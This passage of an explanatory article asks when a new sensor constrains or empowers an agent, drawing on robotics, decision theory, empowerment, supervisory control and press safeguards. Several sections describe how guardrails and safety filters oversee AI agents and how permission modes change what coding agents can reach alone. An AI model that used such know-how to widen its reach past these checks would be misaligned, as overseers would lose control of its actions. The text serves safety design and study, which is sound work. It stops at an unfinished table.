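# When an Added Perception Ability Constrains an AI Agent and When It Empowers It

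## What does it mean for perception to constrain or empower an agent?

In robotics and artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and acts on them. Examples include a delivery robot and a program that edits files and runs commands on a computer at its user's request. Engineers keep giving such systems new ways to perceive, such as cameras, radar, and software that picks out faces in a crowd or passwords in a document. An addition can make the system more powerful or, as a pedestrian detector might, hold it back. Sometimes the same hardware does both. A car's forward radar can trigger the brakes, and it can also keep the car at 70 miles an hour behind a lorry without the driver using the pedals.

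Whether an added perception ability constrains or empowers an agent, and whether anyone is safer as a result, depends on factors that a sensor's data sheet doesn't cover, such as where the signal goes and what the designers let the system do before the sensor was added. Distinguishing these factors requires a few terms.

### Sensors, policies and guards

A *perception ability* is any added means of sensing, reading or recognising something. Roboticists define sensors loosely. LaValle's 2009 tutorial, *Filtering and Planning in Information Spaces*, gives no precise definition and uses the term for devices that respond to outside stimuli and provide signals to a larger system. Even under this loose definition, whether a device is a sensor depends on what it is connected to. A light-dependent resistor on a workbench is just a component whose resistance varies with the light, but it becomes a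 sensor when it is wired into a robot. A wireless card, built for communication, also becomes a sensor when a robot uses signal strength to work out where it is.

There is a tidier mathematical version in the section of LaValle's textbook headed *11.1.1 Sensors*. Take a set X of possible states of the world, a set Y of possible readings, and a mapping h that gives the reading for each state. The useful object is the set of states that could lie behind a reading y:

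H(y) = {x in X : h(x) = y}

From the reading y alone, the agent cannot tell apart the states in H(y). A "null sensor" gives the same reading in every state, so all of X falls into a single group, while a perfect sensor puts every state in its own group. Most sensors fall somewhere between, such as one that registers only whether a whole number is odd or even and so sorts the numbers into two groups. Adding a reliable new sensor to what the agent already has splits some of the existing groups.

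When a sensor is noisy, one state can produce several readings, so the groups overlap. A person detector is noisy in this way if it sometimes fails to register a person (a *miss*) or reports one who is not there (a *false alarm*). Even a flawless sensor can leave much unknown. LaValle's example is the pad in the ground at a drive-through restaurant, which reliably provides one bit of information, whether a car is on it, but not what kind of car it is or how fast it is moving.

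A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to each thing the agent might observe. "If the pad registers a car, open the barrier; otherwise keep it shut" is a complete policy for a simple agent. An agent can respond only to differences it can observe, so a finer sensor makes more policies possible.

A *guard* is a component outside the agent's policy that can block, limit or override the agent's actions. In robotics it is usually called a "safety filter". *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes two parts of such a filter: a monitor that scores how much safety margin remains, given the current state and perhaps the intended action, and a fallback policy that supplies a safe action instead. For agents that operate a computer, a guard is usually called a "guardrail". In the tests of *OSGuard* (2026), a guardrail receives the user's instruction,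 the current state of the screen and the agent's proposed action. It must allow the action, block it as unrelated to the task, or block it as unsafe.

The *permitted actions* are the actions the system allows in a given situation, which can be far fewer than the agent's equipment would support. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes "affordances", such as internet access or the means to run code, from the permissions that limit what an AI system may do with them. The *reachable outcomes* are the states of the world that the agent can bring about through its permitted actions. A bank clerk who may issue payments can reach the outcome "the client has the money". If the bank then requires a colleague to approve each payment, the clerk can still reach that outcome, but not alone.

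### Three yardsticks

There are at least three ways to measure whether a new sensor constrains or empowers an agent: by the number of actions it is permitted, the number of outcomes it can reach, or the expected harm, which is the sum of each harmful event's probability multiplied by its severity. Arguments about whether a sensor made a system more or less powerful often shift between these measures. Expected harm is close to what engineers and lawyers mean by risk. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robotics, uses "risk" to mean the likelihood and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act likewise combines the probability of harm with its severity (European Commission, *Article 3*).

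An agent can be allowed fewer actions and still be able to bring about the same outcomes. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) lists 599 outcomes that a computer's owner would want to control, such as deleting a file outside the working folder or reading a file of credentials, and examines which of those outcomes three coding agents could bring about under 13 different settings. One of the agents, OpenCode, has a Build mode for doing work and a Plan mode for thinking it through, and in Plan mode the main agent may not edit files in the ordinary way. OpenCode can still reach the same 537 outcomes in Plan mode as in Build mode, because other routes to them stay open. Gemini CLI's Plan mode does close routes, and the agent can reach 76 outcomes in it, compared with 552 in its other modes.

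The same study also has an opposite case. Codex, the third agent, has a Full Access mode that drops the requirement for a reviewer's approval. This mode raises the number of outcomes within reach only from 597 to 599, but it lets the AI bring about all of them alone, up from 53%. Although these settings don't involve perception, the same reasoning applies to a guard that gains a sensor and starts forbidding something. Whether the ban reduces what the agent can achieve depends on which other routes the guard leaves open.

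Reachable outcomes can also grow with no change at all in permitted actions. Zhang and Shell (2021), in *Lattices of sensors reconsidered when less information is preferred*, describe a robot that can reach its goal from one junction only by turning left and from another only by turning right. If the two junctions look alike to the robot, no choice of turn is sure to make progress. A sensor that distinguishes them can make the problem solvable. The robot could turn both ways all along, and nobody granted it a new action. (Zhang and Shell add that finer sensing is not always welcome, since some tasks come with the condition that the robot must not learn certain things.)

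Expected harm can also rise while the other two counts stay the same. Adaptive cruise control uses sensors to keep a car at a chosen speed and a set distance from the vehicle ahead. A driver can break the speed limit with or without it, and a count of permitted actions would be the same either way. Yet *Adaptive cruise control spurs drivers to speed* (2021), a release from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), reports that drivers were substantially more likely to speed with the system on. The Hill's *Study links adaptive cruise control to increased crash risk* gives the figures for the 40 drivers studied, who were speeding 95% of the time with the system and 77% of the time under manual control. The researchers translated this difference into a 10% higher risk of a fatal crash, an estimate calculated from speeds rather than observed crashes. The estimate may also omit some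 of the system's benefits, since IIHS (2024) associates adaptive cruise control with longer following distances and less tailgating.

### Compared with what, and how often

"More" and "less" need a *baseline*, the arrangement in force before the perception ability was added, and the choice of baseline can change how large the ability's effect appears. Nissan sold some of its Rogue cars with ProPILOT Assist, a system that steers within the lane and controls speed while the driver supervises. According to IIHS, these cars had 62% fewer front-to-rear crashes per car than Rogues with no crash-avoidance features. Rogues with only collision warning, automatic braking and adaptive cruise control had 54% fewer than the same unequipped cars, so most of the reduction was present without ProPILOT Assist. The remaining advantage was just as large on slower roads, where the system offers little, and the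 differences were greatest in the dark. Jessica Cicchino, who ran the analysis, found that the ProPILOT cars were more likely to have good headlights.

Some baselines don't isolate the effect of a single perception ability. *Advanced driver assistance*, an IIHS overview by Mueller, reports that Waymo's driverless taxis had 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities and years. This compares a whole automated system with a person, so it doesn't measure what any one of the taxi's sensors contributes.

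The other quantity is *exposure*, or how often, how long or how widely people use a system. Traffic researchers account for it in their figures. Cicchino (2017), in *Effectiveness of forward collision warning and autonomous emergency braking systems*, counted crashes per insured vehicle year so that a model would not look dangerous just because it was common. Exposure also limits how much harm a safety device can prevent. Mueller cites an estimate that if automation drove every mile on American interstates and never crashed, road deaths would fall by at most 17%, because most fatal crashes happen on other roads. A system that is safer per trip may still cause more harm in total if people make enough extra trips with it.

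### Where the signal goes

Gao and colleagues point out that detecting a danger prevents nothing unless someone or something can intervene in time. They call the power to modify, reject or replace an action "intervention authority". A new signal can go to the agent's own decision-making as another input its policy depends on, to a guard that may overrule the agent, or to a human overseer who may or may not act on it.

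Cars offer the best real-world evidence that the effect of perception depends on where its output goes, because manufacturers have used similar forward-looking sensors to warn drivers, apply the brakes, and control the car continuously. Rear-end crashes fall by 27% when the system only warns the driver of an impending collision, and by about half when it can also brake. Mueller takes both figures from Cicchino's study, which compared cars with these features to the same models without them in 22 states. When the sensors feed software that steers and controls speed continuously, IIHS finds no reduction in crashes beyond what warning and braking already provide.

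The comparison is imperfect. Buyers chose these features as options, so part of the difference may come from who bought them. The crash records do not show whether the steering software was on at the time, and most owners use it only occasionally, so the missing benefit is weak evidence about the software. The parallel with an AI agent is also loose, since a driver who hears a warning both drives the car and oversees it. Still, the gap between warning and braking is large, because a warning works only if a person leaves it switched on, notices it and responds correctly. In one survey of cars arriving at dealerships, automatic braking was on in 93% of them, while in cars with a lane-departure warning but no steering correction, the warning was on in 57%.

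In a robot, too, a perception signal can go to the planner or to a separate guard. Gao and colleagues describe RoboGuard, a guard for robots that get their plans from a language model. A separate language model, which the user's prompts cannot reach, turns general rules into specific bans for the current scene. If a person is standing in a certain region, the rule against harming anyone becomes a ban on entering that region, and RoboGuard rejects any plan that goes there. This works even if the planner has no information about the person, provided that the guard has a correct description of the scene.

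A designer can also use several destinations at once. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) presents Thea, a software framework for running robots with AI models. Its safety filter measures the clear space around the robot in four directions and gives the model the measurements so that it can account for obstacles when planning. The filter then checks the robot's movements in code that the model cannot skip or override. When unsure, the agent can stop and ask the user. These layers often back each other up, but Gao and colleagues point out that a planner and a guard that rely on the same out-of-date reading can go wrong together.

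### A robot in a corridor

A deliberately simple example makes these distinctions easier to hold on to. A wheeled robot carries supplies along a corridor, many times a day. On each trip it can go fast, go slowly or stop. A person is in the corridor on 10% of trips. Going fast is the only dangerous action, and it is dangerous only when a person is there. (Wheels matter here. Stopping is not safe for every robot, and Gao and colleagues note that a legged one that freezes in mid-stride may fall.)

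At first, the robot cannot tell a trip with a person from a trip without one. In the terms of LaValle's textbook, it has a null sensor, which puts the states "person" and "empty" in the same group. Its owners plan to add a person detector. A perfect detector would separate the two states, but a real one will miss some people and raise some false alarms.

The description is deliberately incomplete. The detector's output could go to the robot's own planner, to a speed limiter that the planner cannot override, or to an attendant with a stop button. Before the detector was added, the owners may have let the robot choose its own speed, or ordered it to go slowly on every trip because nobody could be sure the corridor was empty. Once the detector is in place, they may keep the same number of trips or send the robot out more often.

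Will the robot go fast on more or fewer trips once the detector is installed, and will the people who use the corridor be safer?

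## Can a sensor by itself take options away from an agent?

A sensor by itself takes no options away from an agent that acts alone, uses evidence well, and can use the sensor without penalty. It gives the agent more policies to choose from and leaves every old one available. If the corridor robot moves fast less often once it has a detector, either its planner selected a slower speed or something else, such as a speed limiter, slowed it down.

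### Counting the robot's policies

Without a detector, the corridor robot observes the same thing on every trip, so it has only three policies: always go fast, always go slowly, or always stop. A detector with two readings, "person" and "clear", lets it pair any of the three actions with each reading, which makes 3 × 3 = 9 policies. In general, an agent with m actions and k possible readings has m^k policies. A second sensor with two readings would give the robot four combinations of readings and 3^4 = 81 policies.

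The original three policies are still among the nine. "Always go slowly" has become "go slowly on 'person' and go slowly on 'clear'", which the robot can follow by ignoring the detector. One of the six new policies, going slowly when there is a person and fast when there isn't, is presumably what the owners want. Another is to go fast only when there is a person, and no policy could single people out like this before the detector was added. With a perfect detector, this policy endangers people on 10% of trips, the same as always going fast, but every fast trip is dangerous.

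*Conceptual Logical Foundations of Artificial Social Intelligence* (Werner, 2025) gives the example of a guest who turns on the light in an unfamiliar hotel room at night. Seeing the room leaves fewer possible arrangements of the furniture but gives the guest more strategies.

### Blackwell's theorem

A longer list of policies is useful only if the agent can do at least as well with it as with a shorter one. The statistician David Blackwell proved a general result about this in the early 1950s.

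Let P(y | x) be the probability that one sensor gives reading y when the world is in state x, and let Q(z | x) be the same for a second sensor. Q is a *garbling* of P if someone could produce Q's readings by adding noise to P's, without looking at the world again:

Q(z | x) = Σ_y g(z | y) P(y | x)

Here g(z | y) is the probability of replacing reading y with reading z, and it may not depend on the true state x. The agent's best expected payoff with sensor P is

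V(P) = Σ_y max_a Σ_x p(x) P(y | x) u(a, x)

where p(x) is the probability of state x before any reading and u(a, x) is the payoff from action a in that state. Blackwell's theorem is that Q is a garbling of P if and only if V(P) ≥ V(Q) in every decision problem, whatever the actions, payoffs and starting probabilities. As *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) makes explicit, this applies to a Bayesian decision maker, meaning one who updates probabilities by Bayes' rule and then takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

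*Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) gives a simple proof of one direction of the theorem. An agent with the better sensor can add the noise itself and then decide exactly as it would have with the worse one. In the extreme case, the agent ignores the signal, which is equivalent to replacing every reading with the same blank. A null sensor is therefore a garbling of every sensor, and no sensor can have negative value for an agent of this kind. The same reasoning applies when an agent that already has some sensors gains another. The textbook *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that observing X and Y together is more informative than observing X alone because the agent can always discard Y.

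This guarantee does not cover replacing one sensor with another. *Weighted Garbling* (2024) notes that Blackwell's ordering is demanding and leaves many pairs of information sources unranked. If a camera shows colour but measures distance poorly, and a radar does the reverse, neither is a garbling of the other. A robot that replaces its camera with the radar may no longer be able to sort parcels by the colour of their labels.

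The corridor robot illustrates the theorem with some invented numbers. Suppose a fast trip through an empty corridor scores 3, a slow trip scores 1, a stop scores 0, and a fast trip with a person present scores −50. A realistic detector registers 90% of people and raises a false alarm on 5% of empty trips. A weakened version drops half of all alarms at random, which makes it a garbling of the original. It registers 45% of people and raises a false alarm on 2.5% of empty trips.

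| Detector | Best policy | Average score per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | Always slow | 1.0 |
| Weakened | Always slow | 1.0 |
| Realistic | Slow on "person", fast on "clear" | 2.2 |
| Perfect | Slow on "person", fast on "clear" | 2.8 |

Going fast is worth the risk only when the chance that a person is present is below about 3.8%. After a "clear" reading from the realistic detector, the chance is 1.2%. After a "clear" reading from the weakened detector, it is still 5.9%, so the robot does best to act as it would without a detector, and the weakened detector neither helps nor harms it here.

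A detector can raise the robot's score while making the corridor less safe. The best policy without a detector never sends the robot fast past a person, but the best policy with the realistic detector does so on 1% of trips, because the detector misses one person in ten. Blackwell's theorem is about the agent's payoff, so the safety of people in the corridor counts only as much as the payoff weights it.

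A sensor lets an agent vary how often it takes an action from one state to another. Without information, its chance of taking a given action has to be the same in every state. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) has a medical example in which a patient is in one of two possible states. A decision maker who acts only when the patient has no cough acts 10% of the time in one state and 50% of the time in the other. Acting only when there is a cough changes those rates to 90% and 50%, respectively. The realistic detector lets the corridor robot go fast on 95% of empty trips and only 10% of occupied ones, but the robot can still go fast at the same rate on both.

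### Empowerment and the box

Counting policies gives no idea of how much an agent can influence its surroundings. A robot bolted to the floor of a sealed room might have billions of policies that all come to nothing. *Empowerment*, a measure that Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005, is an attempt to quantify this influence. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the channel capacity from an agent's actions to its later sensor states:

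E = max_p(a) I(A; S)

A is the action, or a sequence of actions, and S is what the agent senses afterwards. The mutual information I(A; S) is the average number of bits that S reveals about which action the agent took. Empowerment is the maximum of this quantity over all the ways the agent might choose its actions, so it measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does. In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor states the agent can reach, so an agent that can reach eight has 3 bits. Salge and colleagues reproduce a map of a 10 × 10 maze in which an agent can take five steps. Empowerment in the maze ranges from 3.46 bits, where the agent can reach 11 squares, to 5.52 bits, where it can reach 46.

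Adding a sensor cannot lower empowerment, so long as it changes neither the world nor the existing sensors. If S′ is the new sensor's reading, then

I(A; S, S′) = I(A; S) + I(A; S′ | S)

The last term is the extra information S′ provides about the action once S is known, and it can't be negative. This holds for every way of choosing actions, so the maximum can't fall either.

Klyubin and colleagues showed the effect in a grid world with a box in the middle. On each turn the agent could move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it was. They compared four versions, in which the agent either could or could not push the box, and either could or could not sense the box's position. The agent always sensed its own position. They calculated the agent's empowerment over five steps from each starting square.

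When the agent could push the box but not sense it, empowerment was the same everywhere, as if there were no box. Empowerment rose in the squares near the box once the agent could also sense it. A fixed box blocked the agent's way and so lowered empowerment nearby, by the same amount whether or not the agent could sense it.

A smaller version is easy to check by hand. The agent starts immediately west of the box and has two steps, and we count the final arrangements of agent and box that it can produce.

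| Box | Arrangements within reach | Distinguishable without sensing the box | Distinguishable when sensing the box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushable | 16 | 13 (3.70 bits) | 16 (4.00 bits) |
| Fixed | 11 | 11 (3.46 bits) | 11 (3.46 bits) |

If the agent steps east and then back west, it ends up where it started but has pushed the box one square east. If it stands still for two turns, it ends up in the same place, but the box hasn't moved. An agent that senses only its own position can't distinguish these results. There are three such pairs, which account for the difference between 13 and 16. There are none when the box is fixed.

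The agent can produce the same 16 arrangements whether or not it senses the pushable box. Salge and colleagues make the same point about the original experiment, where the agent's actions create no new states of the world and the sensor only lets it distinguish states that already existed. So empowerment can rise without the agent gaining power over the world. A sensor that recorded the agent's own past moves would raise empowerment further. Because there are 25 possible two-step sequences, the agent would have 4.64 bits everywhere, even beside the fixed box, without gaining any control.

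Other definitions separate influence from perception. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) measures the capacity from actions to future states of the world rather than to sensor readings. If the small example is scored by its final states, the pushable box gives 4 bits whether or not the agent senses it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) keeps a "sensor" in the definition but uses it to select which parts of the future state count. Anyone who reports that a sensor empowered an agent therefore needs to say which measure they used. In the box experiment, the sensor takes nothing away from the agent on any of these measures.

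### Luck and reliable reach

The box calculations leave out the most useful thing about a sensor, which is that a real agent can look first and then decide what to do. In them, the agent fixes its whole sequence of moves in advance and looks only at the end.

Suppose a lock has a three-digit combination and jams permanently after one wrong attempt. An agent that doesn't know the combination can dial any of the 1,000 codes, so it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening the lock. If the agent gets a camera that can read the combination off a note on the far wall, it can open the lock every time. The camera doesn't let the agent dial any new codes, and opening the lock was already possible without it.

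Werner's definition of ability captures the difference. An agent can achieve a result if it has a strategy that leads to that result in every outcome the strategy leaves possible:

there is a strategy π such that, for every outcome K of π, the result holds in K

The order of the two clauses matters. For every combination there is a code that opens the lock, with or without the camera. But the agent needs the camera to have a single strategy that works for every combination, which is to dial what the note shows.

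The same conclusion holds for empowerment if the calculation takes into account what the agent knows before it acts. Suppose the agent must dial a code, and the only result that counts is whether the lock opens. Without the combination, every code has the same 1 in 1,000 chance of working, so the agent's choice doesn't change the odds and its empowerment is zero. An agent that knows the combination can choose whether the lock opens, which gives it 1 bit of empowerment. Salge and colleagues cite a general proof by Capdepuy that knowing more about the current situation never lowers an agent's average empowerment.

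Lucky outcomes still matter for expected harm, because more attempts produce more of them. If a thousand agents without cameras each try one such lock, they will open one on average.

A sensor may also reveal something the agent can't change. Csaky (2026), in *Prediction and Empowerment*, proves that an agent can identify a hidden fact perfectly and still have zero empowerment. The agent beside a fixed box is a milder case, since it can see the box but can't move it. In both cases the sensor neither adds nor removes control.

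### When seeing more leaves an agent worse off

Blackwell's theorem assumes that acquiring a sensor doesn't change the probabilities of the different states. That is reasonable for a robot watching the weather, but people may behave differently once they learn what an agent can see.

The economist Thomas Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, gives many examples in which being unable to receive a message is an advantage. A threat works only if it reaches the person it is meant for. "Stop crying or I'll give you something to cry about" doesn't work on a child who is crying too loudly to hear it. Similarly, a kidnapper can't expect a ransom without some way to contact the victim's family. Schelling suggests that a law confining the family as soon as a kidnapping occurred might make the crime unprofitable, though he admits that it may be impractical.

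Being able to read a message can leave an agent worse off. In an example with invented numbers, a blackmailer demands 10 from a victim and can commit to doing 50 worth of damage if the victim doesn't pay. A victim who can read the demand pays and loses 10. If the victim can't read it and the blackmailer knows this, the blackmailer has no reason to make the threat, and the victim loses nothing. The victim does worst when they can't read the demand but the blackmailer thinks they can. The blackmailer then makes the threat and carries it out, and the victim loses 50. Schelling says explicitly that ignorance protects only when the other side knows about it. He writes that soldiers facing a riot should catch no one's eye and not blush at jeers, so the crowd can see that no messages are getting through.

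A blackmail victim who can read the demand still has every policy available to one who can't, including "never pay". But once the threat is in place, the victim does better by paying than by refusing, and a blackmailer who expects the victim to see this has a reason to make the threat. The victim's ability to read takes away the blackmailer's confidence that the message will have no effect. If the victim could make a binding and visible promise to ignore all such demands, being able to read them would do no harm.

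Being unable to receive messages can also help an agent when no threats are involved. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a post about the book, describes two parachutists who land in unknown mountains and have to find each other. One has deliberately broken their radio so that it can transmit but not receive. That parachutist announces a position and sits down, so the other has to do all the climbing.

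Schelling's historical cases are at most suggestive. He notes that state troops put down the Detroit race riot of 1943 after the local police had failed, and suggests that outsiders are harder to intimidate because they are less receptive to a crowd's unspoken threats. But state troops differ from local police in many other ways, including numbers and equipment, and he doesn't try to separate these effects. The logical point doesn't depend on these cases. It applies whenever someone else's behaviour depends on what the agent can perceive, as with a blackmailer, an owner who rewrites a guard's rules, or a colleague who stops checking the corridor because the robot now has a detector.

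Sensing can also use up resources. In the corridor example, the realistic detector adds 1.2 points per trip, so it is worth having only if its computing, power and delay take away less than that. The weakened detector isn't worth any such loss. Switching a sensor off saves the resources needed to run it, but not those used to build it, such as the energy an animal spends growing an eye. Salge and colleagues expect evolution to reduce both the eyes and the vision-related brain activity of fish that live in permanent darkness. When Klyubin and colleagues used simulated evolution to select an agent's sensors, they applied a small penalty for each one, so an extra sensor had to add enough empowerment to outweigh its penalty.

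Perception and action may also compete for the same channel. Csaky proves that if everything linking an agent's actions and observations passes through an interface that can carry b bits, the influence of actions on later observations and the influence of observations on later actions add up to at most b bits. With a 10-bit interface, if 8 bits go to observations that shape what the agent does, at most 2 are left for its effect on what it later observes. A new camera on a robot's already crowded radio link could reduce the robot's control in this way, although the operator could restore that control by turning the camera off.

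The remaining assumption is that the agent interprets its sensor readings correctly. Suppose the corridor robot has the weakened detector and treats every "clear" reading as proof that the corridor is empty. It goes fast on those trips, and its average score falls from 1.0, the score without a detector, to −0.05. The opposite mistake does less harm, because a robot that distrusts even the realistic detector and always goes slowly misses the gain but still scores 1.0.

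*Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules* (Whitmeyer, 2023) considers a broad class of updating rules that distort the correct Bayesian probabilities in the same way whatever signal produced them. Bayes' rule is the only one in the class for which more information never hurts in any decision problem and always helps in at least one.

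## What decides whether a guard with better sensing permits more or less?

A guard with better sensing permits more if it used to forbid anything that might be dangerous, and less if it used to allow anything that might be safe. When two situations produce the same reading, the guard must treat them the same way. If going fast is safe in one and dangerous in the other, the guard will be wrong in one of them whether it permits or forbids going fast, and its designers must choose which mistake they prefer.

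A *cautious guard* permits an action only if it is safe in every situation the guard cannot rule out. A *permissive guard* blocks an action only if it is unsafe in every situation the guard cannot rule out. Without a detector, the corridor robot's speed limiter cannot tell whether a person is in the corridor, so a cautious limiter never lets the robot go fast and a permissive one always does.

### Intersections and unions

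Let A(x) be the set of actions that are safe in state x, and let H(y), as before, be the set of states that could lie behind a reading y. After that reading, the guards permit these actions:

Cautious: C(y) = ⋂ A(x), over all x in H(y)

Permissive: P(y) = ⋃ A(x), over all x in H(y)

The cautious guard permits only actions that are safe in every state in the group, and the permissive guard permits any action that is safe in at least one of them.

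Now suppose a reliable new sensor splits the group into smaller ones. An action that was safe throughout the old group is still safe throughout each part, so the cautious guard has no permission to withdraw and may have new ones to grant. An action that was unsafe throughout the old group is still unsafe throughout each part, so the permissive guard has no ban to lift and may have new ones to impose. Whatever the true state x,

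C before ⊆ C after ⊆ A(x) ⊆ P after ⊆ P before

With a perfect sensor each group contains a single state, and both guards permit exactly A(x).

The corridor has two situations and the robot has three actions, which makes six pairs. Only one of them, going fast with a person present, is unsafe.

| Guard | Pairs permitted without a detector | Pairs permitted with a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 5 |
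| Permissive | 6 | 5 |

With the detector, the cautious guard adds one pair, going fast in an empty corridor. Supplies arrive sooner, but people are no safer, since the robot never went fast past them under this guard anyway. The permissive guard removes the dangerous pair, going fast past people. Both guards use the same detector, and its signal goes to the same place.

The realistic detector from the earlier example sometimes reads "clear" when a person is present and "person" when no one is, so neither reading proves whether someone is there. If the cautious and permissive guards followed their rules strictly, both would act as if they had no detector. A strictly cautious guard can use an imperfect detector only if a "clear" reading is never wrong, and a strictly permissive guard only if a "person" reading is never wrong.

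A guard with a noisy detector needs a tolerance. Suppose it allows a fast trip whenever the chance that a person is present is below 5%. Without a detector the chance is 10%, so the guard blocks every fast trip. With the detector, a "clear" reading lowers the chance to 1.2%, so the guard allows the fast trip. If the tolerance is 15% instead, the guard allows every fast trip without a detector. With the detector, a "person" reading raises the chance to 67%, so the guard blocks the fast trip.

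Once the detector is in place, these two guards behave identically, permitting speed on the 86.5% of trips when the detector reads "clear". If the robot always goes as fast as the guard allows, it passes a person at speed on 1% of all trips under either guard. That is up from zero with the 5% tolerance and down from 10% with the 15% tolerance, so nobody could tell from the finished system whether the detector had made the corridor safer.

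The result also assumes that the guard's rule stays the same. If owners install a detector and also relax the guard from cautious to permissive, the number of permitted pairs may rise from four to six, but the extra danger comes from the new rule.

### What supervisory control theory proves

Engineers have studied guards of this kind since the 1980s under the name supervisory control. Ramadge and Wonham, who began the theory, survey it in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989). The theory treats a factory line or a communication network as something that produces a sequence of events. A *supervisor* observes the events and can disable some of them, such as a machine starting a job, but not others, such as a machine breaking down. It limits which events can happen next but doesn't choose among them.

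The designers specify K, the set of event sequences that they will accept, and want a supervisor under which the system can produce exactly those sequences. For this, K has to be *controllable*, meaning that no event outside the supervisor's control can turn an acceptable sequence into an unacceptable one. If L is the set of all sequences the system could physically produce and Σu is the set of uncontrollable events, the condition is

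KΣu ∩ L ⊆ K

K also has to be *observable*, meaning that if two acceptable histories look the same to the supervisor, no event may be acceptable after one and unacceptable after the other. The central theorem is that a suitable supervisor exists if and only if K is both controllable and observable. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, credit the result to Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988) and to another group that published the same year.

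In the version Ramadge and Wonham state, K must contain at least one sequence and every beginning of each sequence in it. The designers need an exact model of the system. The supervisor may miss some events or confuse them with one another, but it must do so in the same way every time, which excludes a detector that misses people at random. The model covers the order of events but not their timing or probability.

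In the corridor, K is everything except a fast trip past a person. Without a detector, K is not observable, because the histories "a person came in" and "nobody came in" look the same, but going fast is safe only after the second. No supervisor can then permit exactly the five safe pairs. A perfect detector makes K observable, but K is still not controllable if a person can step into the corridor after the robot has set off at speed, because the supervisor can't prevent the person from entering. A supervisor that can only forbid actions would then have to forbid all fast trips, however good its sensing.

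Tong and Cai (2026), in *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation*, restate that the classical supervisor excludes every event that would break the specification after at least one history consistent with its observations. This is the cautious guard's intersection rule, where an event that can't occur after a given history counts as harmless for that history.

In an example from Ramadge and Wonham, a missing sensor makes a vehicle wait longer. Two vehicles travel from station A to station B on a one-way track with four sections, and they must never be in the same section. Stoplights control the entrances to sections 1, 2 and 4, but the supervisor gets no signal when a vehicle moves from section 1 into section 2. With that signal, it could let the second vehicle leave the station as soon as the first had entered section 2, and hold it at the light at section 2. Without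 the signal, it can't be sure that section 1 is empty until the first vehicle enters section 3. The paper's solution is stricter and keeps the second vehicle at the station until the first has entered section 4. Its method never disables an event that the supervisor can't observe, so it doesn't use the light at section 2.

When a guard can observe everything, there is always a single least restrictive way to keep the system within K. If it can observe only part of the system, there may not be, because what it permits now affects what it will be unable to rule out later. Suppose the corridor robot can pick up a fragile load without the guard noticing, and going fast with such a load is dangerous. The guard could forbid picking up fragile loads and permit going fast, or do the reverse. Neither policy permits everything the other does, and permitting both actions is unsafe.

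The intersection rule therefore needs a qualification for long sequences of decisions. Finer sensing never shrinks what a cautious guard permits when the set of possible situations is otherwise fixed, but over a long sequence it guarantees only that the old policy is still available. Designers who recalculate the whole policy after adding a sensor might replace one that permits speed and forbids the load with one that does the opposite. Good policies can also be hard to find in practice. Wonham and colleagues note that software can quickly check whether a specification is observable, but that constructing the supervisor can take an impractical amount of computation.

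The theory also includes permissive guards, for cases where several supervisors share the work and each has only a partial view. In *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication* (2015), a "permissive" supervisor enables an event when in doubt, and the event goes ahead only if every supervisor enables it. *Decentralized Supervisory Control with Communicating Supervisors Based on Top-Down Coordination Control* (2014) gives the condition that makes this safe: whenever an event would break the specification, at least one supervisor must be able to disable it and have enough information to be certain that it should. *Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete Event Systems for Bisimulation Equivalence* (2011) describes the opposite arrangement, in which each supervisor disables an event unless it is safe after every history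 the supervisor can't rule out, and one supervisor's approval is enough for the event to go ahead.

A permissive guard can be perfectly safe when another guard observes what it cannot. Suppose two cameras each cover half of the corridor. If each feeds a permissive guard and the robot needs permission from both to go fast, the arrangement works perfectly, because one camera or the other will detect any person. If each feeds a cautious guard and permission from either is enough, the robot never goes fast, because neither guard can rule out a person in the other half.

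### The light curtain on a power press

The classical supervisor can block events but can't make them happen. Wonham and colleagues explain that the word "supervisor" distinguishes this "disabling agent" from a controller, which is conventionally a "forcing agent". Tong and Cai study supervisors that act only by forcing events, as an emergency shutdown does. They find that the intersection rule has no simple counterpart for these supervisors, because forcing one event pre-empts all the others that were possible at that moment. In one of their examples, three histories look alike to the supervisor, and only the second needs intervention. Forcing one event prevents the violation but also cuts off something acceptable after the first history. Forcing a choice of two events fixes that but cuts off something acceptable after the third.

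Metalworkers have used the same sensor both to block an action and to force one. A mechanical power press drives a ram down onto a bed to cut or shape metal, and the operator may have to reach between them to load each part. A light curtain sends beams of light across the opening to receivers. If a hand interrupts the beams, the curtain can keep the press from starting or, if the press has a suitable brake, stop the ram partway down. In this role the curtain is a guard, and a person still has to start each stroke with hand buttons or a pedal.

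The same curtain can also be wired as a trigger. EHS Today's *Machine Safeguarding* (2004) describes this arrangement, known as "presence-sensing device initiation". The operator reaches through the beams to load a part, and the press starts as soon as the operator's hands come out, without a button being pressed. The press still stops if a hand goes back in, so both wirings permit a stroke in the same situation, when the opening is clear, and counting permitted pairs would not distinguish them. The difference is that a "clear" reading causes a stroke with the trigger wiring but only allows one with the guard wiring.

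This matters most when the reading is wrong. Suppose the curtain briefly reads "clear" while the operator's hand is under the ram. With the guard wiring, the ram stays still unless someone also presses the buttons or the pedal at that moment, but with the trigger wiring, the false reading starts the ram. The curtain should then detect the hand and stop the ram, but it can't if the fault persists.

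Some invented numbers show how much the baseline matters. Suppose an operator steps on the pedal too early on one reach in 100,000, the curtain gives a false "clear" on one reach in a million, and the two faults are independent.

| Arrangement | Strokes onto a hand |
|---|---|
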